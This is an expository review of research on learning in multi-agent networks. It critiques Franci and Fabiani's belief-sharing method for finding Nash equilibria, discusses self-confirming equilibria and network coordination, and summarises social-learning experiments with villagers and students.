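| | Table 1, L | Table 1, R | Table 2, L | Table 2, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 7, 3 | 3, 7, 5 | 9, 6, 6 |
| B | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 6, 11 | 5, 7, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |

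In the profile (B, L, 1), everyone gets 10. Player 1 would get 0 by switching, player 2 would get 6 and player 3 would get 5, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In each of the other seven profiles, at least one player gains by switching.

Suppose player 2 thinks that the others are equally likely to play T with table 1 or B with table 2. The expected payoff is then 3.5 from L and 5.5 from R, so player 2 should choose R. If player 2 instead holds separate beliefs about the row and the table, it knows only that T and B are equally likely and that the two tables are equally likely. It multiplies these probabilities to give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, and chooses L because the expected payoff now seems to be 6 from L and 5.75 from R.

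Separate beliefs also make rewards harder to interpret. If players 1 and 2 choose B and L, player 1 gets 10 or 5, depending on which table player 3 chooses. Player 1 must therefore assume something about player 3 before it can treat a reward as evidence about player 2. Franci and Fabiani assume that the likelihood of a reward given a single opponent's strategy is known and fixed.

### The theorems

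Franci and Fabiani keep Huang and colleagues' conditions on the network, the steps and the strength of the evidence in one reward, and again assume that best responses converge if the shared belief stays fixed. They also assume that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that, for any two profiles, some agent can distinguish them from its rewards, whatever it plays.

According to the theorems, under these assumptions all agents' beliefs converge to the same limit, which gives the equilibrium probability 1. The formula for the speed of convergence is the same as before, with the equilibrium in place of the true state. The theorems for separate beliefs have the same form.

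Another version drops the doubly stochastic weights and requires only a strongly connected network. Each agent's KL divergence then counts in proportion to its influence weight, as in ordinary social learning. As before, the agents need a safeguard against swapping beliefs forever.

Franci and Fabiani list two further improvements on Huang and colleagues, one of which is that each agent may have its own step size. Agents can still agree then, but the speed formula can't be right for all of them, because it divides the same log-odds by sums of steps that differ between agents. Suppose three agents each have a KL divergence of 0.339, and their steps sum to 9.2, 4.6 and 4.6 respectively. The formula gives log-odds of 3.12 for the first agent and 1.56 for the others. In fact all three end up near 2.08, the average of what each agent's own evidence adds, so an agent with larger steps has more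 influence.

Franci and Fabiani's other claimed improvement is a weaker identifiability condition, but their condition is stronger. It requires agents to distinguish every pair of profiles, while Huang and colleagues only require them to distinguish the true state from each false one. If the rewards in the example are the payoffs plus ordinary noise, Huang and colleagues' condition holds, but Franci and Fabiani's fails for (T, L, 2) and (B, L, 2). These profiles differ only in player 1's own strategy, so player 1's rewards can't separate them. The other players' rewards can't either, because under both profiles player 2 gets 7 from L and player 3 gets 5 from table 2.

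### Two profiles that nobody can tell apart

To illustrate identifiability, Franci and Fabiani suppose that all rewards of 6 or more look the same. They then list the profiles that each player can't distinguish from the equilibrium when everyone plays it. Their own formula gives longer lists:

| Player | Profiles listed in the paper | Further profiles under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B, L, 1), (B, R, 1) | (T, L, 1), (T, R, 1) |
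| 2 | (B, L, 1), (T, L, 2), (B, L, 2) | (B, R, 1), (T, R, 2), (B, R, 2) |
| 3 | (B, L, 1), (B, R, 1) | (B, L, 2), (B, R, 2) |

Only (B, L, 1) appears in all three of the paper's lists, so the players seem able to identify it together. In the longer lists, (B, R, 1) appears three times as well.

The paper's lists include only profiles that contain the player's own equilibrium strategy, but the update rule does not let player 2 dismiss profiles with R just because it plays L. The rule compares profiles only by what the *other* players do in them. Players 1 and 3 do the same thing in (B, L, 1) and (B, R, 1), so player 2's reward is no evidence either way. Player 1 gets 10 in one profile and 6 in the other, and player 3 gets 10 and 11, but these rewards all look the same. The odds between the two profiles therefore stay roughly where they started, and each ends up with a probability of about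 one half.

The players still choose the equilibrium strategies, because B and table 1 are the best responses of players 1 and 3 whether player 2 chooses L or R, and player 2's best response depends only on their choices. But the belief never settles on the equilibrium. The same happens with separate beliefs. By the paper's lists, neither player 1 nor player 3 can tell L from R, which violates the condition the example is meant to illustrate.

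Player 2 could close the gap by lowering its probability for every profile that contains R, but its reports would then reveal its strategy, which the method is supposed to keep private. The alternative is more informative rewards. With ordinary noise, player 1 can easily tell an average reward of 10 from an average of 6.

In general, other agents can learn an agent's strategy only if it noticeably affects somebody else's reward. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* makes a similar point about repeated play, where players learn the distribution of their opponents' strategies only if the signals at the end of each round are informative enough. Strategies also stay private only temporarily, because if the method succeeds, every agent ends up certain of what everyone else plays.

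### What the simulation tests

Franci and Fabiani ran each algorithm 100 times on this game, for 10,000 rounds. All three players communicated with each other, and the step size in round *t* was 1/(*t* + 100). Each run started from random strategies and used random likelihoods over eight possible rewards instead of the likelihoods from the example. On average, all three players gave their highest belief to the equilibrium.

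A profile can have the highest belief even when that belief is small. The steps add up to only about 4.61 over 10,000 rounds, so by the speed formula the log-odds on the equilibrium reach 4.61 times the average KL divergence. The table assumes the divergence is the same for all seven other profiles.

| Average KL divergence per round | Belief in the equilibrium after 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
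|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 0.339 (a 70% reading) | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

All beliefs start at 0.125, so even a belief of 0.18 would be the highest. With a divergence of 0.339, reaching a belief of 0.99 would take about 24 billion rounds. If the random likelihoods were spread evenly over all distributions of eight rewards, the average divergence between two of them would be 7/8, and the belief after 10,000 rounds would be roughly 0.8.

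Chance also has almost no effect because the steps are small. With three agents who get 70% readings, it would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.04 over the whole run, so the spread between runs must come mostly from the different likelihoods.

A more serious limitation is that the players hardly have to learn anything to find the equilibrium. If they assign equal probability to all profiles, player 1 expects 6.25 from B and 4.25 from T, player 2 expects 6 from L and 5.75 from R, and player 3 expects 6 from table 1 and 5 from table 2, so their best responses are already (B, L, 1). Because the first steps are about 0.01, the beliefs are still almost uniform after the first round, and the players move to the equilibrium almost at once. The simulation therefore shows that players can recognise an equilibrium while they are playing it, but it does not test whether sharing beliefs leads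 them there.

The simulation also leaves out sparse networks, though this probably matters little for three agents. On the line with one informed agent, agents 1 and 2 stayed 0.68 apart in log-odds at full strength, and steps of 0.01 would reduce this gap below 0.01. Agreement could take much longer in a large network of groups with few links between them.

### Where the rewards come from

The proof follows that of Huang and colleagues, so it requires the average belief ratio to be a supermartingale. This holds in their game because the true state affects every cost from the first round, whatever the agents do.

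Franci and Fabiani put the equilibrium profile in the place of the true state. But while the agents are still learning, the others may not be playing their equilibrium strategies, and an agent's reward depends on what they actually play. Suppose an agent gets a high reward 70% of the time if its opponent plays the equilibrium strategy and 30% of the time if the opponent plays another one. A high reward multiplies the belief ratio of the other strategy to the equilibrium one by 3/7, and a low reward multiplies it by 7/3. If the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, the average multiplier is 1, as in ordinary social learning. If the opponent plays the other one, it is

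0.3 × 3/7 + 0.7 × 7/3 ≈ 1.76.

With a step size of ½, the average is still 1.27, so the ratio rises and the supermartingale step fails. The agent correctly learns what its opponent does, but the theorem requires it to learn something else.

This can make the conclusion false. Consider two agents who play rock–paper–scissors with a fourth option, truce. The game is symmetric, and the table shows the row player's payoffs.

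| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Truce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Truce | −2 | −3 | −4 | 1 |

Both agents choosing truce is the only equilibrium without randomising, because in every other pair of choices at least one agent would gain by switching. Whatever an agent plays, its average reward is different for each of the opponent's options, so the identifiability condition holds. With Laplace noise, the evidence from a single reward is also bounded.

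Suppose both agents start with rock and think the opponent's four options are equally likely. Each then expects −2 from truce and −1.25 from each of the other options. Offering a truce is a best response only for an agent who believes the opponent will offer one with probability above 1/3, so neither does. Each keeps getting evidence from its rewards that the other hasn't offered a truce either. Their belief in the equilibrium therefore falls from 1/16 towards zero, whereas it should rise to 1 according to the theorem.

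The proof would be valid if, from the start, every reward were generated as if the opponents were playing their equilibrium strategies. The equilibrium would then be a fixed state, like the value of a stock. But whoever generated the rewards would already have to know the equilibrium, and the agents would not be playing against each other.

### What can be proved instead

A weaker result holds without the supermartingale. Suppose that from some round on, the agents keep playing the same profile, and that some agent's rewards distinguish that profile from every other. Earlier rounds shifted the log-odds by a finite amount, while the evidence from later rounds adds up without limit, so all agents become certain of the profile they are playing. Since each agent best-responds to that belief and keeps its strategy, the profile must be a Nash equilibrium.

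This argument doesn't need a unique equilibrium, and it covers whichever one the agents settle on. It leaves open whether they settle at all.

Agents who are close to an equilibrium usually stay there if each would lose by switching. In the three-player game, everyone plays (B, L, 1) once all of them give it a probability above 7/11, or about 0.64, whatever else they believe. Player 2 needs the highest probability, because L earns 7 less than R if the others choose T and table 1. While the belief stays above that level, rewards come from the equilibrium and the original proof applies. Small steps make it unlikely that bad luck will push the belief back down.

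Agents whose beliefs follow each other's play resemble those in fictitious play. According to *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026), researchers have proved that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, potential games, games with two players and two actions each, and some supermodular games, but not in all games.

Fictitious play, however, tracks how often each action is played, so agents who use it in the truce game could settle on playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, which is also an equilibrium. Franci and Fabiani's agents assume that a single profile generates all their rewards, so no belief they can hold describes random play correctly.

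### One equilibrium, and best responses that settle

The assumption of a unique equilibrium rules out many problems in which agents need to coordinate, such as the five robots' choice of targets. Even the three-player example has a unique equilibrium only if players can't randomise. If they can, there is another in which player 1 plays T 70% of the time, player 2 always plays R, and player 3 picks table 1 five times in six. The players' average rewards in that equilibrium are about 5.7, 6.5 and 5.4, well below 10. Some games, such as rock–paper–scissors without truce, have no equilibrium without randomising, so there is no true profile to learn.

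The assumption that best responses settle under a fixed belief comes from work in which it rules out some games. In the model of Wu and colleagues, agents hold beliefs about an outside fact, so play can cycle even if those beliefs never change, as in the ring game. In Franci and Fabiani's model, an agent's belief already covers what the others do. An agent with a fixed belief therefore has the same best response in every round, so play settles immediately unless two strategies tie.

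The assumption therefore requires almost nothing, but it does not guarantee an equilibrium. Franci and Fabiani define an equilibrium under a shared belief as a profile in which everyone best-responds to that belief, even if the others play something else. If the three players were all certain of (T, R, 2), their best responses would be T, L and table 2, so their play would contradict their belief. They would then revise it, and the assumption does not ensure that the revisions end.

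In the same game, play may never settle if beliefs change too fast. Suppose each player best-responds to what the others did in the last round, starting from (T, L, 1). Player 1 switches to B to get 10 instead of 0, player 2 switches to R, and player 3 switches to table 2. At (B, R, 2) all three want to switch back, so they alternate between the two profiles forever. Slowly changing beliefs make this cycle less likely, but a proof would have to show that they prevent it.

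### Other ways to learn an equilibrium

In *Actively Learning Equilibria in Nash Games With Misleading Information*, Franci, Fabiani and Bemporad (2025) instead use an external observer who asks agents for their best responses to chosen profiles, learns how each agent reacts, and predicts an equilibrium, even if the agents mask their answers. Because the observer chooses the profiles, the data no longer depend on where play happens to be. This requires a central party, which the belief-sharing algorithms were meant to avoid.

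Fabiani and Bemporad (2025) show in *An active learning method for solving competitive multi-agent decision-making and control problems* that if the observer's estimates of the agents' reactions converge, those reactions have a stable profile. The paper does not assume beforehand that one exists.

*Decentralized Learning of Belief-Dependent Generalized Nash Equilibria under Partial Observability* (Pokou and Le Cadre, 2026) keeps the process decentralised but returns to a fixed state, an unknown payoff parameter that nature draws once. Agents see their neighbours' actions and learn the parameter. Each agent samples a value from its belief and adjusts its action as if that value were true. The agents' actions don't affect the parameter, so the problem with the rewards does not arise.

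*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) lets players learn each other's strategies and does not require a unique equilibrium. Each player keeps its belief and strategy fixed for a long stretch of rounds, then may test the belief against what the others played. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still draw a new one, and is more likely to do so when its expected payoff is low.

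When such experiments are rare, the players spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria, because beliefs that contradict actual play don't last. Among these equilibria, they favour those where the worst-off player does best. In the truce game, each player gets 1 from the truce and an average of 0 from randomising over the other three options, so they should end up at the truce.

However, their players must see everyone's actions and search many beliefs. If ten agents have three strategies each and express probabilities in tenths, each agent has 66 possible beliefs about one opponent and roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ about all nine.

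The agents of Kiremitci and Sayin also see only their own payoffs, but they avoid the moving target because each keeps mostly to one action throughout a phase. Nearly all payoffs in a phase therefore come from the same action profile or ones close to it. Phases lasted 250 rounds in the tests of equilibrium selection. In the truce game, two such agents would both try the truce in about one phase in sixteen. If they measured their payoffs accurately, both could be content only in those phases, and both would eventually commit to the truce.

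## How agents can agree and still miss the best outcome

Agents can share a belief, play an equilibrium given that belief, and still do worse than they would if they knew the state. In the running game, this can happen without the extra cost that made agent 1's payoff informative no matter what anyone played.

### A trap in the running game

Suppose all three agents start with a belief of ½ and an action of ½. Each agent's cost is 0.125 plus noise in either state, which gives it no evidence about the state, so its belief stays at ½. Its best response is then also ½, so no agent changes its action. If the agents knew the state, they would all play 0 or all play 1, and their costs would be only noise.

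Huang and colleagues prove, without assuming that costs reveal the state, that agents reach a shared limit belief. That result still holds here, since the agents share the belief ½ and play its equilibrium. The trap violates the paper's identifiability assumption, which requires that at every strategy profile some agent can tell the states apart. An agent that plays *x* has costs that differ by ½ − *x* between the two states, so it learns something from every action except ½. The assumption therefore fails only at the profile where every agent plays ½.

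The profile in which everyone plays ½ can still attract agents who start elsewhere. Suppose that state 1 is true and bad luck in the first rounds takes the group to a belief of 0.4, with actions to match. The agents' costs carry evidence for state 1, so their belief rises. But the KL divergence is only 0.019 per cost when everyone plays 0.4, and it falls to 0.005 at 0.45. With steps of 1/(*t* + 1) and average luck, the belief reaches only about 0.43 after 10,000 rounds. The random shocks shrink along with the evidence, so the group will probably keep moving towards ½ without ever crossing it. A group that starts at 0.6 moves away from ½ because its evidence gets stronger as it goes.

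The group can end only at ½ or at the truth, because any other shared belief leads to actions that distinguish the states.

One fix is to include an agent whose costs are informative whatever it plays, as agent 1's were with the extra cost. Another is for an agent to experiment. If agent 1 plays 1 while the others play ½, its cost is still 0.125 in state 1 but rises to 0.625 in state 0. This raises its average cost by 0.25 and gives a KL divergence of 0.368. Playing 0.6 raises its average cost by only 0.01 and gives a divergence of 0.019. Small experiments therefore give slightly more evidence per unit of added cost but take longer.

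Agents who minimise their current expected cost never experiment. According to *Bayesian Quadratic Network Game Filters*, forward-looking agents might accept a lower payoff now to gain information, but they would also have to consider how their actions affect everyone's later play. Each agent also has a reason to wait for someone else to experiment, because the experimenter bears most of the loss while all three agents benefit.

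Experiments must not become rare too quickly. If agent 1 experiments in round *t* with probability 1/*t*, and the step size is 1/(*t* + 1), the total expected evidence from its experiments is finite over infinitely many rounds. If it experiments with a constant probability instead, the total expected evidence grows without limit.

### Self-confirming equilibria

The trap is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent best-responds to a belief that its observations never contradict. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin, 2022) studies these equilibria when agents observe only their own payoffs. The agents may not know who affects them, or even that they are in a network.

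In their main example, people choose how active to be on a social media platform. An agent with activity *a* gets

0.1*a* − ½*a*² + *a* × *x*,

where *x* is the combined effect of the others, a weighted sum of their activity. The weights can be negative, as with hostile followers. The best response is 0.1 + *x*, or zero if that is negative. An active agent can work out *x* exactly by dividing its payoff by *a* and adjusting for the known terms. An inactive agent gets zero whatever *x* is, so it never finds out whether it was right to stay away.

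One of their networks has four players, and every link has a weight of 0.2. Player 1 benefits from player 4's activity, player 4 from that of players 1 and 3, and player 2 from everyone's. Nobody affects player 3. Here are three of the self-confirming equilibria:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone active | 0.129 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.146 |
| Player 3 inactive | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.125 |
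| Everyone inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is the one in which all four players are active. Player 3, for example, would gain by being active whatever the others did. But it may believe that they would treat it badly, and while it stays inactive it sees no evidence against that belief. Its inactivity also makes the others worse off. Any subset of the players can be inactive for this reason, so there are 16 self-confirming equilibria.

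Players can also fall into this trap after starting out active. In Battigalli and colleagues' learning process, an active player expects the others' effect to be the same as in the last round, and an inactive player keeps its old expectation, so the number of inactive players never falls. In a variant of the network, players 2 and 4 also harm player 3, again with weights of 0.2. From one set of starting beliefs, play converges to the Nash equilibrium, where player 3's activity is 0.041. From another, player 3 becomes inactive after two rounds because the combined activity of players 2 and 4 briefly reaches at least 0.5. Those two then become less active, and player 3 would do best to return with an activity of 0.045, but it never learns this. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that this is why platforms send emails to inactive users.

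When inactivity is never a best response, for example because players know that all effects are positive, everyone is active and learns *x*, so any point where learning settles is a Nash equilibrium. The same holds more generally when agents observe their payoffs and their own actions do not affect which states they can distinguish. Then, if an agent's belief fits the payoff of its current action, the belief also fits the payoffs of its other actions, so the action it believes is best is in fact best. The running game violates this condition because an agent who plays ½ cannot distinguish two states that it could distinguish by playing anything else.

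Even active players can be wrong if their payoff combines two effects. Battigalli and colleagues add a general benefit that each player gets from everyone else's activity, however active it is itself. In an example with three players on a line, each gets *a* × *x* plus the total activity of the other two, where *a* is its own activity and *x* is 0.2 times its neighbours' total activity. In the Nash equilibrium, their activity levels are 0.130, 0.152 and 0.130. If each player overestimates how much its payoff depends on its own activity, and believes *x* is as large as the general benefit when it is at most a fifth of it, each becomes more active. This raises the other players' payoffs, and those players credit their own activity for the increase. They settle at about 1.6, 1.7 and 1.6, where nothing they observe contradicts their beliefs.

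This mistake makes the players better off. Each gets roughly 2.7 to 2.9, compared with about 0.3 in the Nash equilibrium, where players ignore the benefits they bring to others. A wrong belief can therefore correct for a conflict between individual and collective interests, although in the running game and in the inactive player's case it only does harm.

Sharing beliefs can prevent some of these mistakes. If the unknown fact is the same for everyone, such as the platform's quality, an inactive agent can learn it from active neighbours. But if each agent needs to know how others would treat it specifically, its neighbours may have no evidence to pass on. Sharing beliefs also cannot help if nobody's costs are informative, as at ½ in the running game.

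### Knowing the state without trusting the neighbours

In the game of Rospuskova and colleagues, agents see all signals within distance *r*, and the risky action pays off only if the state is high and every neighbour joins. Agents may still fail to coordinate even when each has enough evidence to be almost certain of the state.

Say that the risky action gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails. An agent should take the risk only if it gives a probability of at least

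*q* = loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 0.75

to the state being high *and* all its neighbours taking the risk. This requires beliefs about beliefs. The agent must give a probability of at least *q* to the high state. It must also give at least *q* to the state being high and its neighbours all having that first belief, and so on without end. Rospuskova and colleagues call the complete series network *q*-belief. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which agents take the risk exactly when they have it, and that no equilibrium has them take the risk in any other case. Network common learning means that when the state is high, the probability that an agent has network *q*-belief approaches one as *r* grows, for every *q* below 1.

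On the infinite line, no agent ever has it at *q* = 0.75 if signals are right 70% of the time. Take an agent who sees signals up to ten steps away on each side, all 21 of them 1s. Its odds on the high state are about 50 million to one. The proof that it should nevertheless play safe goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the next 21 agents to the right all have signals of 0. The agent 21 steps to the right then sees only 0s and plays safe.
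2. The agent 20 steps to the right sees all but one of the signals that its right-hand neighbour sees. Even if the state is high, the missing signal is a 0 with probability 0.3, and the neighbour then plays safe. The chance that this neighbour takes the risk is therefore at most 0.7, which is below 0.75, so the agent 20 steps away plays safe too.
3. The same argument applies to the agent 19 steps away, and so on back to the agent who saw only 1s.

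A larger *r* only makes the chain longer, because each step still involves one unseen signal.

Rospuskova and colleagues generalise this to any path whose two ends have no signals in common and along which each agent sees at most *m* signals that the previous one does not. If signals are right with probability *p*, everybody plays safe when *q* exceeds 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. When *p* = 0.7, this limit is 0.7 for *m* = 1, 0.91 for *m* = 2 and 0.998 for *m* = 5. The loss must then be more than about 2.3, 10 and 410 times the gain, respectively, so a smaller loss is enough to make everybody play safe when *m* is small.

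One such path is enough to keep everyone in the network from taking the risk. If *r* is 10, a line of 21 agents attached to a single agent on an infinite grid leaves all agents on the grid playing safe. The agent at the junction never takes the risk, so its neighbours don't either, and neither do theirs. This happens partly because the risk pays off only if every neighbour takes it too. A rule that required only most neighbours to do so might be less fragile, but the theorem does not cover it.

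### Why the grid does better

On a two-dimensional grid with no such line attached, an agent at *r* = 10 sees 221 signals but misses 21 that its neighbour sees. At *r* = 100, it misses 201. If the state is high, the chance that fewer than 60% of the unseen signals are 1s is about 15% at *r* = 10 and 0.1% at *r* = 100. On the line, the chance that the only unseen signal is a 0 stays at 30% as *r* grows.

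Agents must still be able to rely on neighbours who rely on *their* neighbours. Rospuskova and colleagues therefore have an agent take the risk only if 1s are common in its whole field of view and in every large region it shares with any group of other agents. If an agent's signals pass this test, so does the part of a neighbour's view that it can see. The unseen part of any large region is also large, so it very probably has enough 1s. The number of regions to check grows only like the fourth power of *r*, while the chance of failure in each falls exponentially. For large *r*, an agent who passes the test is therefore almost sure that all its neighbours pass, so taking the risk is a best response.

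The theorem applies to other networks with the same properties, including grids with more dimensions. Efficient coordination is possible on these networks, but not guaranteed. If everyone else on the grid plays safe, playing safe is still the best response, so the bad equilibrium remains.

Agents do worse on a line than on a grid here, even though Morris found that an action spreads more easily along a line than across a grid, where groups are more cohesive. In Morris's game, agents respond to actions they have seen, so they don't need to guess what their neighbours know. Rospuskova and colleagues also cite a companion paper with no unknown state, in which agents only have to choose the same action from several equally good ones. In that game, agents on a line can coordinate better than agents on a grid.

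The two theorems don't cover every network, because a network may have neither a narrow path nor the properties that make learning succeed on the grid. It is also not known whether small local changes to a network can alter the outcome. The results assume signals with two values. Rospuskova and colleagues expect the results to hold for any finite number of values, but consider the question open for infinitely many values.

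### Bayesian players who reach consensus

Matching actions is less fragile when small doubts have small effects. *Learning to Coordinate in Social Networks* (Molavi, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) studies a symmetric game in which players have more reason to raise their actions when others raise theirs. Players see their neighbours' previous actions and update by Bayes' rule. In every equilibrium of the kind it studies, all players eventually take the same action and get similar payoffs, even if some started with much better information.

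An earlier version of the model in Molavi (2013), *Essays on Learning in Social Networks*, includes the running game's payoffs as a special case and allows the state to be any number. The proof that agents eventually choose the same action relies on imitation. If agent 1 keeps seeing agent 2's actions, it can eventually copy them, so its long-run payoff is at least as high as agent 2's. In a strongly connected network, this comparison holds in both directions between every pair of agents, so all long-run payoffs are equal. Since the agents want to match each other's actions, equal payoffs imply equal actions.

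Agents can reach consensus on the wrong action. Bayesian agents also fail to learn the state in the example of the two coins that match in one state and differ in the other. If both states are equally likely, both agents play the average of the two states whatever their own coin shows, so their actions reveal nothing about the coins.

Molavi proves that such failures are rare, in the sense that for nearly all signal distributions with finitely many signals, the agents end up playing the action they would choose if they pooled everything they had seen. The coin example shows why. Suppose the matching coins come up heads 51% of the time instead of 50%. An agent who sees heads now plays a slightly higher action than one who sees tails, so each agent can infer the other's coin from the other's action. One round later, both know whether the coins match, and therefore know the state.

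Agents who use the log-linear rule don't get this benefit because they never check whether the coins match. Their only evidence is the difference between 50% and 51%, which has a KL divergence of 0.0002, so they need about 35,000 rounds to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. Such failures are not confined to rare cases, because there are examples where these agents learn extremely slowly near any example where they learn nothing.

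The result also requires signals that do not depend on the agents' actions. Molavi gives an example of a single agent who gets useful signals for two rounds and then keeps getting them only if its second action was more than one unit from the truth. A good second guess therefore ends its learning. Agents in the running game would also stay trapped if they used Bayes' rule, because costs that are the same in both states provide no evidence about which state is true.

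Bayesian agents also have an advantage over DeGroot agents when each agent gets only one signal. Molavi simulates six Bayesian agents on a ring and on a star. In both networks, they reach the best action for their pooled signals after as many rounds as the greatest distance between two agents. On the star, DeGroot agents who weight themselves and their neighbours equally give the central agent's signal three times as much weight as any other. If all six signals are equally precise, the variance of the DeGroot consensus is about 31% higher than that of a plain average.

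### Bayesian players who need not coordinate

In *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018), two forward-looking players each decide in every period whether to invest. Investing costs *c*, and returns 1 only if the state is high and the other player also invests. Each player gets a new private signal every period, regardless of what either player does, and sees the other's past actions but not the payoffs.

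Both players eventually learn the state, and each becomes confident that the other has learned it, that the other is confident of this, and so on. Their signals come from separate sources, so the number of signals that only one player sees keeps growing, unlike on the line. Yet never investing is still an equilibrium, because a player who invests alone loses *c*. The players can miss the best outcome because they settle on a poor equilibrium, not because they doubt what the other knows.

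Basu and colleagues construct better equilibria with waiting periods, which they call cool-off phases. The players first collect signals for a fixed time without investing. They then invest if they are confident enough that the state is high. If either fails to invest, both stop for another fixed period before trying again. In the high state, they eventually invest forever with probability one, and in the low state they eventually stop forever. Very patient players get almost the same payoff as players who knew the state from the start.

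Stopping forever after one failure would be simpler, but a single run of misleading signals could then end investment in the high state. The waiting period lets the players recover. It must be long enough for even the unluckiest player to become confident, so the proof uses longer waits after later failures. If signals are correct 70% of the time, the proof's worst case is that both players have seen only 0s and know it, which lowers the log-odds by 1.69 per period. In the high state, new signals raise the log-odds by only 0.339 per period on average, so the guarantee requires a wait of more than 500 periods after a failure in period 100. Such bad luck is extremely unlikely, so much shorter waits might work in practice.

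### What simple agents do in these games

Agents who don't reason about each other's beliefs can sometimes coordinate where Bayesian players cannot. On the line with *r* = 10, a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, suppose the two states are equally likely and each agent takes the risk if most of the 21 signals it sees are 1s. In the high state, an agent sees a majority of 1s 97% of the time, and its neighbours then nearly always do too, because they share 20 of its signals. Each agent gets about 0.42 on average, including the losses in the low state. Perfect coordination would give 0.5, and the only Bayesian equilibrium gives 0.

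The simple rule isn't an equilibrium, because an agent who sees eleven 1s and ten 0s gives the high state a probability of only 0.7 and should play safe. Among Bayesian agents, this caution would spread until nobody took the risk. Agents who follow the rule without reasoning this way lose a little in close cases and gain much more in the others. But a few agents who do reason this way could disrupt the outcome, because each one that plays safe causes losses for its neighbours.

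The result is different if the agents see and respond to each other's actions, as in the algorithm of Huang and colleagues. Their theorem does not cover this game, because the best response jumps from safe to risky. If everyone starts by playing safe, playing safe remains the best response to the last round, however sure the agents become of the high state. If everyone starts by taking the risk and thinks the high state has a probability above *q*, they keep taking it. The starting actions therefore decide the outcome, and the line has no special disadvantage.

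Simple agents could use the waiting periods from Basu and colleagues. They would play safe while collecting signals and averaging beliefs, then all take the risk in an agreed round, and wait longer after each failure. In the high state, a long enough wait would very probably make all of them confident enough to take the risk together, provided the network is finite and connected, the signals identify the state, and everyone uses the log-linear rule at full strength.

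That argument relies on signals that arrive whatever the agents do. If agents learn about the state only by taking the risk, waiting produces no evidence, and the group is stuck again, as in the running game. Someone would have to experiment, but an agent cannot usefully experiment alone on a network where every neighbour must join. There is no general theorem for agents who share beliefs by a simple rule, learn only from their own payoffs, and must take a risk together.

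## Experiments with people on networks

The proofs so far assume the agents' rules. Most experiments that test whether people follow any of these rules use the same game. The experimenter picks one of two states at random, for example a bag with mostly yellow balls or a bag with mostly blue ones. Each participant gets one private signal, typically right about 70% of the time, and then guesses the state in repeated rounds. Before each new guess, participants see what their neighbours guessed.

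Participants see their neighbours' guesses but not their beliefs, so experimenters test a coarser version of DeGroot's rule, called the majority rule. Each person makes whichever guess was most common in the last round among their neighbours and themselves. If there is a tie, they repeat their own last guess.

### Networks that separate the two models

Bayesians and people who follow the majority rule both guess their own signal in the first round and the majority of the signals they can see in the second. Their guesses differ only from round three, and only on some networks. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, therefore looked for seven-person networks on which the two models differ as much as possible.

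Their main tool is the clan, a group whose members each have at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Like Morris's cohesive groups, clans can keep their view even when everyone outside disagrees. If all members follow the majority rule, they never change their guesses once they all agree.

One of the three networks is a chain of three triangles, with neighbouring triangles sharing a corner. Call the person at one of the shared corners A. Suppose the true state is red, the three people in A's end triangle have blue signals, and the other four have red ones. A sees three blue guesses, including A's own, and two red ones. Under the majority rule, everyone in A's end triangle keeps guessing blue, and the group remains split for ever.

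Seven Bayesians would all guess correctly by round five. B notices that A still guesses blue in round two despite seeing two red guesses, and concludes that the two people behind A both have blue signals. B now knows all seven signals, four red and three blue, so B guesses red again in round three. A knows that B has worked out all the signals, so A infers from this guess that the two people behind B have red signals. A switches to red in round four, and the two people behind A copy A in round five.

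In this network, the third person in the middle triangle is linked to both A and B, each of whom sees everything that person sees and more. Chandrasekhar and colleagues predicted that a Bayesian would copy such a neighbour, but Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) show in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* that copying either one is a mistake in some round. Copying is safe only if the better-informed neighbour also sees everything that the person's other neighbours see. The correction changes the prediction for this position only and leaves the original paper's results intact.

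### Villagers and students

Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran the game in 2011 with 665 people from 19 villages in Karnataka, India, and in 2017 with 350 undergraduates at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Each signal was correct with probability 5/7. Every participant saw a drawing of the whole network and kept a record of all their neighbours' earlier guesses. Games ended at random, after six rounds on average. Villagers earned 20 rupees for taking part and another 100 if their guess in one randomly drawn round was correct, for a total of just under a day's wage. Students earned 50 pesos and could earn another 100.

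The table shows how often participants did something that a group of Bayesians would never do.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong guess that Bayesians would have dropped | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A person fails to copy a better-informed neighbour | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A person reacts to a neighbour who cannot know anything new | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| A person who could have worked out what most signals were follows the majority rule away from it | 94.5% | 60.0% |

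The researchers then estimated which mixture of the two types best explains the whole course of the games. In their model, Bayesians know what share of people follow the majority rule. The best fit has 10% Bayesians among the villagers and 50% among the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the gap between the groups is only about 1.8 times its standard error. The groups also differ in many ways besides education, and the experiment can't show which difference matters.

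The model's Bayesians assume that nobody makes mistakes, but about 13% of second-round guesses go against the prediction that both models share. By round four, at least one person in 58% of the sessions had seen guesses that such a Bayesian would consider impossible. Bayesians who allow for errors would be more realistic, but modeling them takes too much computation. If the basic all-Bayesian model took one second to run for seven people, a version with errors would take about 377 million years.

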